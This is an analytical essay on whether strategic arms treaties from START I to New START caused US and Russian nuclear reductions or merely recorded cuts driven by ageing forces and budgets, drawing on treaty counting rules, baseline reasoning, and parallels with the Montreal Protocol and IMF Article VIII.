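# Did strategic arms treaties cause nuclear reductions, or record cuts that decay and budgets had already forced?

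## What the treaties limited and how a cut can be credited to them

In strategic arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. The treaties cover strategic delivery vehicles (land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers) and the warheads they carry. The two governments signed four such treaties between 1991 and 2010. Before the first took effect, each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its strategic forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The last allowed each side 1,550, though it counted warheads differently.

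Analysts agree that the forces shrank but disagree about why. The codification view is that the treaties mostly recorded reductions the parties would have made anyway, because missiles were wearing out, Russia could not afford new ones and American planners wanted fewer weapons. The constraint view is that the treaties made the forces smaller than they would otherwise have been, or different in kind. The same disagreement will arise over any proposal to cap the computing power used to train AI models, since a cap set above what developers would have used anyway has no effect.

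### The four treaties

A launcher is the silo, mobile vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile. A missile is deployed when it is in its launcher. A warhead is deployed when it is on a deployed missile, or when a treaty's counting rule assigns it to a bomber. A ceiling is the highest number of a counted item that a treaty allows.

| Treaty | Signature and life | What it counted | Main ceilings for each side | Deadline |
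|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | Signed 31 July 1991; in force December 1994; expired 5 December 2009 | Deployed delivery vehicles, and a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile or bomber | 1,600 delivery vehicles, of which 154 heavy land-based missiles; 6,000 warheads, of which 4,900 on missiles | December 2001 |
| START II | Signed 3 January 1993; never in force | Warheads by START I's rules for missiles, but bombers at the number of weapons they were equipped to carry | 3,000–3,500 warheads; none on land-based missiles of multiple-warhead types | 1 January 2003, later moved to 31 December 2007 |
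| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | Signed 24 May 2002; in force 1 June 2003; lapsed 5 February 2011 | "Strategic nuclear warheads", undefined | 1,700–2,200 warheads; no limit on delivery vehicles | 31 December 2012 |
| New START | Signed 8 April 2010; in force 5 February 2011; expired 5 February 2026 | Warheads actually on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber; launchers with and without a missile | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 5 February 2018 |

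Neither START II nor SORT was in force when its deadline for reductions arrived, so only the ceilings of START I and New START ever fell due. The United States ratified START II in 1996 but not the 1997 protocol that postponed its deadlines, and Russia made its own ratification depend on that protocol and on agreements about missile defence. The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* dates the treaty's end to 14 June 2002, when Russia renounced it, a day after the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. SORT's text, in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2002), set the deadline for reductions and the treaty's expiry on the same day, 31 December 2012, but New START replaced it almost two years earlier. START II and SORT may still have mattered, because governments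 plan their forces years ahead and can cut towards a limit they expect to face.

New START ran for its original ten years and a five-year extension agreed in February 2021. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, and Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the United States did not respond.

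### Why the counts do not compare

Negotiators in the 1980s could monitor silos, submarines and aircraft by satellite, but not the number of warheads on each missile. START I therefore assigned a warhead number to each missile type. Under Article III, in the State Department's *START Treaty*, every deployed launcher was assumed to hold a missile, and every missile to carry the number of warheads listed for its type in a shared database. Each party's total was calculated by multiplying missiles by these numbers, rather than by counting the actual warheads.

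For most missiles, the database number was the largest load the type had carried in tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* notes exceptions, such as the American Trident II, which counted as eight warheads though it could carry twelve, and the heavy Soviet SS-18, which counted as ten after tests with twelve or fourteen. The rule could also overstate a force, because empty silos and bombers that no longer had a nuclear role still counted in full until their owner destroyed them by the prescribed method. A party could lower its total by downloading, which means taking warheads off missiles that stay deployed, but START I capped these removals at 1,250 warheads in total. For deeper removals, it also required the owner to destroy the platform that had held the warheads.

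SORT abandoned all of this. It contained no counting rules, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Treaty* (2010) concludes that the parties had no agreed accounting. The United States counted warheads on its operational missiles and weapons loaded on bombers or kept at bomber bases, leaving out some spares. What Russia counted is less clear. Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* reports that Moscow had not publicly stated its method, while the Congressional Research Service reports that Russia left out bomber weapons altogether. The method greatly affected the total. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* puts the force that the United States planned to keep at 1,700–2,200 warheads by the American method, and at nearly 4,000 if one counts everything its submarines under overhaul, its converted submarines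 and its conventionally assigned bombers could carry.

New START brought back agreed counting rules but changed them. Article III of the *New START Treaty* counts the re-entry vehicles actually fitted to deployed missiles (each protects one warhead on its way down), so a missile that can carry eight warheads but carries four counts as four. Each party declared its total twice a year, and inspectors could pick a missile at random and check it against the declaration. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count, and the parties settled on counting one warhead per bomber.

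A hypothetical country has 50 bombers, each equipped for 20 nuclear cruise missiles, the maximum START I allowed for American bombers. START I would count each bomber as ten warheads, for a total of 500. Article IV of the *START II Treaty* would count each as 20, for a total of 1,000. New START would count each as one, for a total of 50. The total falls by nine-tenths from START I to New START, even though the country has the same bombers and missiles.

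The rule also affects how many warheads a country may put on missiles, because New START's limit of 1,550 covers bombers and missiles together. A country with 50 bombers may put 1,500 warheads on missiles if each bomber counts as one, but only 1,050 if each counts as ten. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists called this a "fake" counting rule for that reason. Pavel Podvig, writing on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), concluded that neither side would have to make substantial cuts to comply. He reported that the Americans had offered to count real bomber loads and that Russia objected to the openness this would require. But he doubted that secrecy explained the outcome, since counting a flat ten per bomber would have required no openness. Arms Control Wonk's *Prague Treaty Cuts Are Modest, Real* (2010) replied that the criticism was a little unfair.

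These differences make the percentages usually quoted for the treaties misleading. The Arms Control Association calculates that New START's ceiling of 1,550 is 74 percent below START I's 6,000 and about 30 percent below the top of SORT's range. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the three totals as the same unit, when START I's was attributed, SORT's was undefined and New START's was partly actual. The percentages also measure the gap between ceilings, which may differ from the cut a party had to make. *The “New START” Agreement*, a critical essay from New Paradigms Forum, notes that a party already at 1,700 warheads, the bottom of SORT's range, would have to remove 150, or less than nine percent.

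A country could lower its count under START I or New START without destroying any warheads. Neither treaty tracked warheads once they had left a deployed launcher, and the country could store them. It could later put them back on missiles already deployed, which is called uploading.

### Baselines, binding ceilings and slack

Crediting a treaty with a cut requires comparing a party's force under the treaty with a baseline, which is an estimate of the force that party would have had on the same date without the treaty. A ceiling is binding when it is below the baseline, so that the party must give up something it would have kept or built. Slack is how far a party's actual or expected number is below a ceiling.

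A treaty limit that applies equally to both sides may require only one of them to make cuts. START I limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles, roughly the payload they can lift, to 3,600 metric tons. When the treaty was signed in 1991, that was about 54 percent of the Soviet total, which was more than three times the American total. The Soviet Union therefore had to give up nearly half of its throw-weight, while the United States was already roughly 1,400 tons or more below the limit.

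In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, published in *International Organization*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use the general term "depth" for what such a comparison measures. A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They introduced the measure because a record of good compliance proves little if states mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. Depth depends only on what the treaty requires, so any cuts a state makes beyond those requirements do not add to it.

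Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and signs a treaty with a ceiling of 700, due in seven years. If 50 missiles wear out each year and the country does not replace them, it will have 650 left after seven years. Its baseline is 650, which leaves slack of 50 under the ceiling, so the treaty has required nothing. If the country instead replaces every missile that wears out, its baseline is 1,000, the ceiling binds, and it must cut 300 missiles. An outside observer would see full compliance in both cases, with a fall of 350 in the first and 300 in the second. The larger fall occurred where the treaty required nothing, so the size of a fall does not show whether a treaty caused it and can even mislead.

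How much of a cut can be credited to a treaty therefore depends on the baseline, which nobody can observe. When no trustworthy estimate exists, Downs and colleagues propose using either the status quo at the time of signing or a projection of the year-to-year change before it. They concede that both are crude. In the example of the invented country, the status quo at signing is 1,000 missiles whether or not the country replaces them, so using it as the baseline credits the treaty with a cut of 300 in both cases, which is wrong if the missiles are not being replaced.

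Projecting the prior trend works better if the missiles began wearing out before signature. The projected force then falls by 50 a year to 650, and the treaty correctly gets no credit. But if the missiles begin to fail only in the year after signature, the earlier trend is flat and the error returns. If the country had been adding 20 missiles a year, the projected force would be 1,140 and the treaty would get credit for a cut of 440, even if the money for new missiles had run out in the meantime. Using the trend can also give a treaty too little credit. A country that has been scrapping 50 old missiles a year may plan to stop at 1,000 and stay there, but the projection continues down to 650 and so misses the cut of 300 that the treaty required.

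Dates complicate the test further. START I set interim ceilings of 2,100 delivery vehicles after three years and 1,900 after five, before the final ceiling of 1,600 after seven. If the invented country had an interim ceiling of 800 after three years, it would have to retire 50 missiles early, because with 50 wearing out each year it would still have 850 by then. Without any treaty, it would have been down to 800 a year later. The interim ceiling therefore binds even though the final one does not, but its only effect is to make the same reductions happen sooner.

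A ceiling that is slack at its deadline can become binding later, so a judgement that it was slack needs a date. If the country with 650 missiles recovers its finances and wants 900 by the tenth year, a ceiling of 700 that required no cuts at its deadline now keeps it 200 below the number it wants, provided that the treaty is still in force. START I's limit on throw-weight was a ceiling of this kind for the United States. The Congressional Research Service points out that the country needed no reductions to comply, but could have broken the limit by deploying new and larger missiles while the treaty lasted.

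When Downs and colleagues applied their own measure to START I, they reported a cut of about 30 percent in delivery vehicles and 40 percent in warheads, and judged it significant against either the status quo or the prior trajectory. But they heavily qualified this judgment, because both baselines describe the behaviour of a political system that no longer existed. They likened using them to measuring the depth of the NATO alliance by comparing Germany's conduct during and after the war. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after it signed START I, and three years before the treaty took effect. A credible baseline for the Russian cuts therefore has to come from what the factories were producing, how long the existing missiles could last, and what the new state could pay for.

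## The case that the treaties recorded cuts already under way

The codification view draws on a general argument about what we can learn from states' compliance with their treaties. By the early 1990s a number of lawyers and political scientists, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, had found that states mostly complied with international agreements even though violators faced little punishment. Abram and Antonia Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues treat as central to the school, blamed most violations on vague treaty language, governments' lack of means to comply, and social or economic upheaval. They thought states needed better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness, rather than threats.

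Downs and colleagues accepted the findings but not the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating limits they expect to break, so the treaties they sign are more likely to be easy to keep than other possible treaties. A high compliance rate may mean that states would keep almost any promise, or only that they make promises that require little of them.

They illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now hold 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts few mistakes in either place and decides that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra that rehearses less can switch from Mahler to easier music, such as Haydn, and make few mistakes even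 if it is poorly prepared. Her count means little unless she knows how hard the music was. A treaty's depth corresponds to the difficulty of the music.

### Why deeper cuts need longer punishments

Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to explain why deep treaties are harder to keep, and they apply the same reasoning to arms. In the model, two states each charge tariffs of 100 percent when they do not cooperate. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it keeps its own tariffs high while the other cuts. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods. The treaty survives only if the cheat loses at least as much over those periods as it gained by cheating.

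Under the utility function in the article's appendix, deeper cuts need longer punishments to deter cheating, because the benefit of a small joint cut grows roughly in proportion to the cut, while the extra gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut. Suppose a 5 percent cut is worth 10 units a year to each state, and cheating brings an extra 15 units once. Losing the treaty for two years would deter cheating, but losing it for one year would not. A 10 percent cut is then worth 20 units a year, but cheating brings an extra 60, so the punishment must last three years. At 20 percent, the numbers are 40 and 240, and the punishment must last six years.

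This example leaves out interest. Including it makes deep treaties even harder to sustain, because states give less weight to losses in the distant future. At the 5 percent rate that Downs and colleagues assume, a state that loses the treaty forever loses only about 19 times its yearly benefit, so beyond some depth no punishment is long enough to sustain a treaty. In their calculation, a tariff cut of 5 percent requires a punishment of two periods, and 37.19 percent is the deepest cut that even an endless punishment can support. Those figures depend on values chosen for illustration, so they can't be used to estimate how deep an arms treaty could go.

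In arms control, the other side would usually punish a violation by also building beyond the limits. The model predicts that where such threats are weak, states will either sign shallow treaties or break deep ones. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, as an example of broken promises. They report that arms control scholars regard it as both the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons each, above the treaty limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

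Environmental treaties fit the prediction too. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) compared a set of them and found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement. This strong association accounts for only a little over half of the variation between treaties, so a lack of penalties is not enough to show that a particular treaty was shallow.

### SALT and START

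Downs and colleagues judged that the strategic arms treaties of the 1970s were shallow. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for land-based missiles. The United States was building no more of them, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles and improve the missiles they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have required significant reductions in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 percent by 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, could rise by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between SALT II's limits and the weapons programmes that both sides had already planned.

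Comparing the treaty limits with what the two governments intended to build gives better evidence for the codification view than any record of compliance. The evidence is not conclusive, because governments may revise their plans during negotiations to fit the limits they expect. But a treaty that lets the number of weapons grow by half or more cannot have required much disarmament.

Downs and colleagues were much less sure about START I. They asked whether it and other treaties from the end of the Cold War showed that deep arms control could work without enforcement, and wrote that "there is no easy answer". They were inclined to count START I as deep, along with the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. They hesitated because their baseline for the Soviet side came from a state that had since dissolved. Their article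 gives the reasoning behind the codification view, but they do not conclude that START I merely recorded existing plans.

The article also allows that a deep treaty can last without much enforcement if circumstances change so that states have less reason to cheat. Downs later suggested that the end of the Cold War had done this for American and Russian arms control, at least for the time being. This could have happened in two ways. Russia may have stopped wanting, or being able to afford, many of its missiles, in which case it would have given them up without a treaty. Or it may have been willing to give them up only if the United States did the same. It would then have had no reason to cheat as long as the Americans complied, but it would have kept the missiles without a treaty. Both explanations predict full compliance with no punishments, but the treaty caused the reductions only if the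 second is right.

Compliance with a treaty is weak evidence about whether the treaty was deep or shallow. Suppose that states keep 95 percent of shallow treaties and 80 percent of deep ones. If half of all treaties are deep, learning that states kept a particular treaty lowers the chance that it was deep from 50 percent to about 46 percent. If only one treaty in ten is deep, the chance falls from 10 percent to about 9 percent. The estimate depends mostly on how common deep treaties are, and the selection argument gives reasons to think that they are rare.

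It is reasonable to doubt at first that an unfamiliar treaty changed much, but better evidence about the particular treaty, such as production figures or force plans, should outweigh that initial doubt. Downs and colleagues say only that compliance is often high because treaties demand little. To show that START I had no effect, one would need evidence that the Soviet Union or Russia would have made the same cuts by the same dates without it.

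### The ozone treaty as a parallel

Economists have tried to estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The protocol first required countries to cut production and consumption of the main CFCs by half from 1986 levels by 1999. Downs and colleagues compare the arms treaties to the protocol and observe that most of the reductions in CFC emissions came before ratification. They quote the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who wrote in 1994 that the protocol "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish".

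A cut made before a treaty is ratified would not necessarily have happened without the treaty. In March 1985, governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer that committed them to keep negotiating. Firms and governments could then have started reducing CFCs because they expected binding limits to follow. Similarly, START I took effect more than three years after it was signed, so cuts made in between may have been made because the treaty was expected to take effect.

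Economic theory supported Murdoch and Sandler's claim. A country that stays out of an environmental treaty still benefits when the members reduce pollution, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. The economist Scott Barrett argued that many countries will join only if cutting pollution is cheap compared with the benefit to each of them. But at that cost, most of them would have made the cuts without a treaty, so a treaty with many members can do little more than record those cuts.

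Sandler and Murdoch tested this idea in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, using data from the late 1980s. If each country reduces pollution only as far as suits its own interests, the theory predicts that cuts will rise with national income in a nearly straight line. They found that income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences between countries, and concluded that the cuts were consistent with countries acting without cooperation. But the cuts could also be consistent with cooperation, because if every country agrees to the same percentage cut, large economies with large emissions will cut more tonnes than small ones.

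In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, Wagner (2009) later found that much of the emissions data were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that these estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations Environment Programme. The estimation method also seemed to create a false link between income and cuts. Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported data and rejected the positive, linear relationship.

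In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) defended their choice of data. They argued that governments in the 1980s had acted on the same data, which was the information available then, and that the United Nations figures could be misleading for large producers that were stockpiling CFCs. The point about information is fair if the aim is to explain why governments made their choices, but it is less helpful for establishing how far emissions really fell before the protocol took effect. Wagner showed that the evidence for voluntary cuts was unreliable, but not that the protocol's first targets were demanding.

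*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) instead estimated how CFC production would have changed without the protocol. It used data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments managed CFCs separately. Production rose with income until income reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, then fell. Projecting this pattern forward, the paper estimated that world production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the protocol, which implies that the protocol had a very large effect.

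A fifty-year projection from thirteen years of data is an unreliable baseline. It assumes that governments would have kept responding to income as they had before 1988, even as scientists learned more about the damage to the ozone layer. The two studies also cover different periods. Murdoch and Sandler explained early cuts and the modest first targets, while Swanson and Mason projected decades ahead, to a time when later amendments had made the protocol a full phase-out, so the protocol could have required little at first and much more later.

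The Montreal Protocol could also have required little of some countries and a great deal of others. Swanson and Mason estimate that the richest countries had reached the point where production falls, while poorer countries would have increased theirs for many years without the treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also argues that some nations, including the United States, gained from acting alone on ozone, although he relies on Murdoch and Sandler for this. Later research therefore did not support the claim that the protocol simply codified voluntary cuts. That claim may be right about rich countries in the late 1980s, but it is probably wrong about the treaty as a whole.

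### New START as a one-sided cut

Five Republican senators who opposed ratifying New START argued that it was uneven in the same way. James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe gave their reasons in minority views attached to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty (2010). They wrote that Russia was already below the limits on delivery vehicles and launchers because of the "atrophy" of its forces, so only the United States would have to eliminate any. They concluded that the treaty "effectively requires unilateral U.S. reductions" and that the United States seemed to have received nothing in return.

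The senators thought the treaty recorded cuts already under way in Russia, but not in the United States. They assumed that its ceilings would force the United States to retire missiles and bombers it would otherwise have kept, and their complaint that the treaty was a bad bargain depended on that assumption.

The senators also argued that the treaty would fail to restrain Russia later, when it rebuilt its forces. They pointed to the lenient counting rule for bombers and to sea-launched cruise missiles, which New START did not count. They thought Russia could easily have well over 2,000 actual strategic warheads by the end of the treaty's ten years. This is a good objection to the limit of 1,550 warheads. It has less force against the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because each bomber counted as one under that limit, just as each missile did. If Russia had recovered enough to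 want more than 700, the limit would have stopped it.

General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told the committee that without a treaty, Russian forces would be free of limits and the United States would have little insight into them. American planners would have to guess, he testified, and might build too little or too much. If he was right, the senators were wrong to take the existing American force as the baseline, because the size of the force without a treaty would depend partly on what planners believed about Russia.

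The senators also believed that President Obama supported a ten-year plan to modernise nuclear weapons only because he needed votes for ratification. If they were right, the treaty led the United States to spend more on nuclear weapons than it otherwise would have, an effect that is separate from the treaty's ceilings and that depth does not measure.

Alexander Golts, deputy editor of the Russian online newspaper *Yezhednevny Zhurnal*, agreed with the senators that Russia was already under the ceiling on delivery vehicles and that only the United States would really disarm. Writing in The Moscow Times in January 2011, after the Senate had voted for the treaty, he said that Russia's total would fall further as old missiles reached the end of their lives. But he concluded that the gap in missile numbers endangered neither country and had no bearing on the security balance. Russia would keep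 more than 1,000 deployed warheads, and its submarines and mobile missiles would survive a first strike. Even one or two warheads that got through American defences would do unacceptable damage.

This led Golts to a different complaint from that of the senators, who objected that the United States was giving up weapons for nothing. He thought that if Obama mainly wanted disarmament, he could have cut American forces on his own, as George W. Bush had done, without a treaty that revived Cold War provisions on verification and missile defence. In his view, Obama wanted the treaty to help his "reset" of relations with Russia.

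They disagree partly about whether unequal numbers matter, which has no bearing on the treaty's effect on force levels, and partly about what the United States would have done without the treaty. Golts showed at most that Obama could have cut forces without one. A president with the authority to make a cut may still decide against it because the Senate objects or because Russia has promised nothing in return. Golts did not estimate how far Obama would have gone alone, so his argument leaves open whether New START made American forces smaller.

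The day after New START expired, Baev (2026) wrote in *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial* that the treaty had never obstructed Russia's modernisation programme. He pointed out that Russia had commissioned its eighth submarine of the new Borei class, and had tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that the treaty did not cover.

New START, however, expressly allowed each side to modernise and replace its forces, so new weapons do not show that its ceilings had no effect. A country can replace every missile it has and still own fewer than it would like. Weapons the treaty did not cover are better evidence for Baev. But he also expected that both sides might now load more warheads onto their missiles. If either side does so because the limit has ended, the limit had been keeping down the number of warheads it deployed.

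## The case that the treaties changed what was cut

The constraint view makes four independent claims about the treaties: they made each side cut further than it would have alone, they determined which weapons were cut, they held numbers down after the original reasons for cutting had passed, and they let governments spend less by making the other side's forces easier to predict. Any of these could be true even if Russia and the United States would have cut some missiles without a treaty. If the fourth claim is true, the budget cuts that the codification view cites resulted partly from the treaties.

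Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, made most of this case a year before the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I. He edited the Arms Control Association's magazine and was writing while armies in both halves of Europe were shrinking without any agreement. He conceded that negotiation was slow and that governments often used it to justify new weapons as bargaining chips. But he thought unilateral cuts would be shallower, easier to reverse and less well chosen.

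### Deeper totals

Bunn's argument that treaties deepen cuts depends on domestic politics. A leader who wants to cut forces can defend the decision at home by pointing to what the other side has promised. In 1990 the Bush administration was resisting large cuts in NATO forces until a treaty obliged the Soviet Union to make cuts too. Many analysts believed that Gorbachev could not make further dramatic cuts until the West accepted negotiated ones. Few of the unilateral reductions had touched strategic forces. If both governments were waiting for each other, then without a treaty they would have kept larger forces than either wanted.

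Bunn did not expect START I to lower the totals much. Its supporters advertised a 50 percent cut, but he estimated that strategic forces as a whole would shrink by 10 to 20 percent, because the treaty excluded some weapons and undercounted others. A bomber that carried only gravity bombs and short-range missiles, for example, counted as one warhead. He expected each side to end up with an arsenal about as large as the one it had when the talks began in 1982.

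Both sides then moved faster than the treaty required. In 1996, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* reported that the United States had 1,607 delivery vehicles and had made 99 percent of its required cut. The former Soviet states had gone from 2,500 in 1990 to 1,760, completing 82 percent of their required cut. Both totals were already below the interim ceiling of 1,900, which did not take effect until December 1999.

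The interim ceilings therefore forced no cuts on the dates they took effect. But the American total had come to within seven of the final ceiling of 1,600, which suggests that the Pentagon was aiming at it, since a government scrapping weapons purely for its own purposes would have had no particular reason to stop there. The former Soviet total is harder to interpret because it was still falling.

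By the time of New START, the treaty's supporters accepted much of the view that it recorded Russian cuts already under way. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate in December 2010 that Russian forces were already under the limits or close to them, and had been shrinking for ten years. Richard Lugar, a Republican who supported ratification, expected Russia to have only about 350 deployed missiles by the deadline for meeting the limits, half the ceiling of 700 for deployed missiles and bombers combined.

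The American cuts may have been smaller than they looked, too. In the first chapter of Albertson and Sokov's *Beyond New START* (2023), Mike Albertson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes much of the American reduction as bookkeeping. The United States stopped counting B-1 bombers and launchers converted for missile defence, which had counted under START I. It also altered some B-52 bombers and submarine launch tubes so they could no longer use nuclear weapons. If he is right, the five Republican senators who complained of unilateral American disarmament overstated how much the United States gave up under the treaty.

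Critics of the constraint view can also argue that better relations produced both the treaties and the cuts. Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, published after New START expired, argues that treaties follow geopolitics and do not override it. Its author, who had supported both the treaty and its extension, observes that the deepest agreements came only as the Cold War was ending. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits Bunn's equally well, since better relations may have led to the cuts by making a treaty possible.

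### The Soviet heavy missiles

START I set a more specific limit on the SS-18, a very large land-based missile that the treaty classed as heavy. Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* notes that only the Soviet Union had missiles of this class, so the limit affected only Soviet forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), the treaty required a 50 percent cut, to 154 missiles with 1,540 warheads, and the Soviet government promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 launchers a year for seven years. That schedule would eliminate 154 launchers, so the starting force was 308 missiles with ten warheads each, or 3,080 warheads.

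The treaty's separate limit on heavy missiles meant that the Soviet Union had to give up half of them however it arranged the rest of its force. The general ceilings would not have required this, because all 308 would have fitted under the limit of 4,900 warheads on missiles, with room for 1,820 warheads on other types. The treaty also barred new types of heavy missile, mobile launchers for heavy missiles, and increases in their launch weight or throw-weight, but it let the Soviet Union go on modernising the ones it kept.

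A government that only wanted to save money might well have cut different weapons. Bunn pointed out that unilateral cuts tend to follow cost, and that the most threatening weapons are not always the most expensive. The Pentagon, for example, was pressing ahead with anti-satellite weapons in 1990 despite budget cuts. A poor country that wants to keep its warheads has good reason to keep a missile that carries ten of them in one silo. Retiring 154 such missiles gives up 1,540 warheads, ten times as many as retiring 154 single-warhead missiles.

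The same concentration alarmed the United States, because a few missiles could attack many targets. Bunn called Soviet missile warheads the most worrisome part of the arsenal and expected a real cut of half in them, but little change in overall strength. START I therefore probably cut some kinds of weapons more deeply than the arsenal as a whole.

Those who hold the codification view can reply that heavy missiles also wear out. The Soviet Union agreed to this limit in 1991, but by the deadline of December 2001 Russia was much poorer and its force was ageing. It had also lost free use of some Soviet bases. Lugar lists Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus among the countries where American inspectors worked under START I. If Russia would have had fewer than 154 heavy missiles by the deadline anyway, the limit was not binding at that date, and the yearly schedule can only have made some retirements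 happen earlier.

The ban on new heavy types is harder to explain as a record of decline, since a country can replace missiles that wear out. But it cannot do so without money, even if a treaty allows it. Soviet leaders may also have accepted the whole arrangement because they had already decided they could spare the missiles, in which case the treaty recorded their decision without influencing it.

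### Whether treaties constrain or screen

Political scientists have tried to separate the effect of signing a treaty from the effect of whatever led a state to sign it. Two papers from 2005 tried this for an economic agreement, Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. In 2000, Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable governments that had not.

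von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the IMF usually urges a country to sign after it has removed its restrictions. She compared this to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. If sick people take the drug and healthy people refuse, comparing the two groups afterwards shows little about whether it works.

Using records for up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, von Stein found that countries changed their behaviour before signing. In roughly the four years before they signed, the share of future signatories that imposed restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. She then fitted a model that allowed for unmeasured influences on both signing and later conduct, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In this model, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without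 them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries, because the effort needed to join keeps out governments that would not comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign a treaty, but that the treaty can still constrain them later. If circumstances change and a government is tempted to break its promise, it has a reputation to protect. They also argued that compliance before signature can be an effect of the treaty, if a government is preparing to join. This may be true of the cuts made before START I took effect.

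They also disputed the statistics. When they removed only von Stein's correction for unmeasured influences from her model, the estimated effect for countries a year past their last restriction rose only from 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between her result and the earlier one therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the passage of time.

Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching each of 66 signatories with a similar country that had not signed and had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of them. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions, though the uncertainty was large, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries, which were von Stein's main concern.

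None of these estimates carries over to strategic arms. The IMF studies could compare many signatories with many countries that stayed out, but no country comparable to Russia declined to sign START I. Even for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a nuclear treaty with many members, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes thirteen quantitative studies with varying results and considers whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all.

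Financial treaties may also be unusually effective. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Even if Article VIII did constrain governments, that would therefore be weak evidence that an arms treaty did. If Article VIII merely screened for governments that would have complied anyway, arms treaties might still constrain states, because a state that breaks an arms limit risks a build-up by its rival, while a state that breaks Article VIII mainly risks its standing with investors.

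The dispute suggests a test for New START. Von Stein concluded that the IMF's Article VIII does little to constrain a government once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. Russia signed New START when it was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, and neither condition lasted. If the treaty only screened for governments already willing to comply, Russia should have exceeded the ceilings, or left, once it could afford more weapons and wanted them.

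### Ceilings that outlast the weakness

Bunn expected ratified treaties to pass such a test better than informal restraint, because reversing course becomes harder once a government has ratified limits and destroyed weapons. Of the reciprocal steps the United States and the Soviet Union took in 1963 and 1964, only the ban on most nuclear testing, which they had put in a ratified treaty, was still in force by 1990. President Reagan had abandoned the unratified SALT II with moderate political damage, but had failed to undo the ratified 1972 treaty on missile defences.

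George W. Bush left the missile defence treaty in 2002, so ratification had made leaving harder without preventing it. Russia's response gives Bunn some support, since Russia dropped START II, which was not in force, but stayed in START I, which was. Lugar reminded the Senate that Moscow had earlier implied its START I obligations depended on American compliance with the missile defence treaty. On the codification view, Russia gave up nothing by staying in START I, because it had little money for new missiles in 2002.

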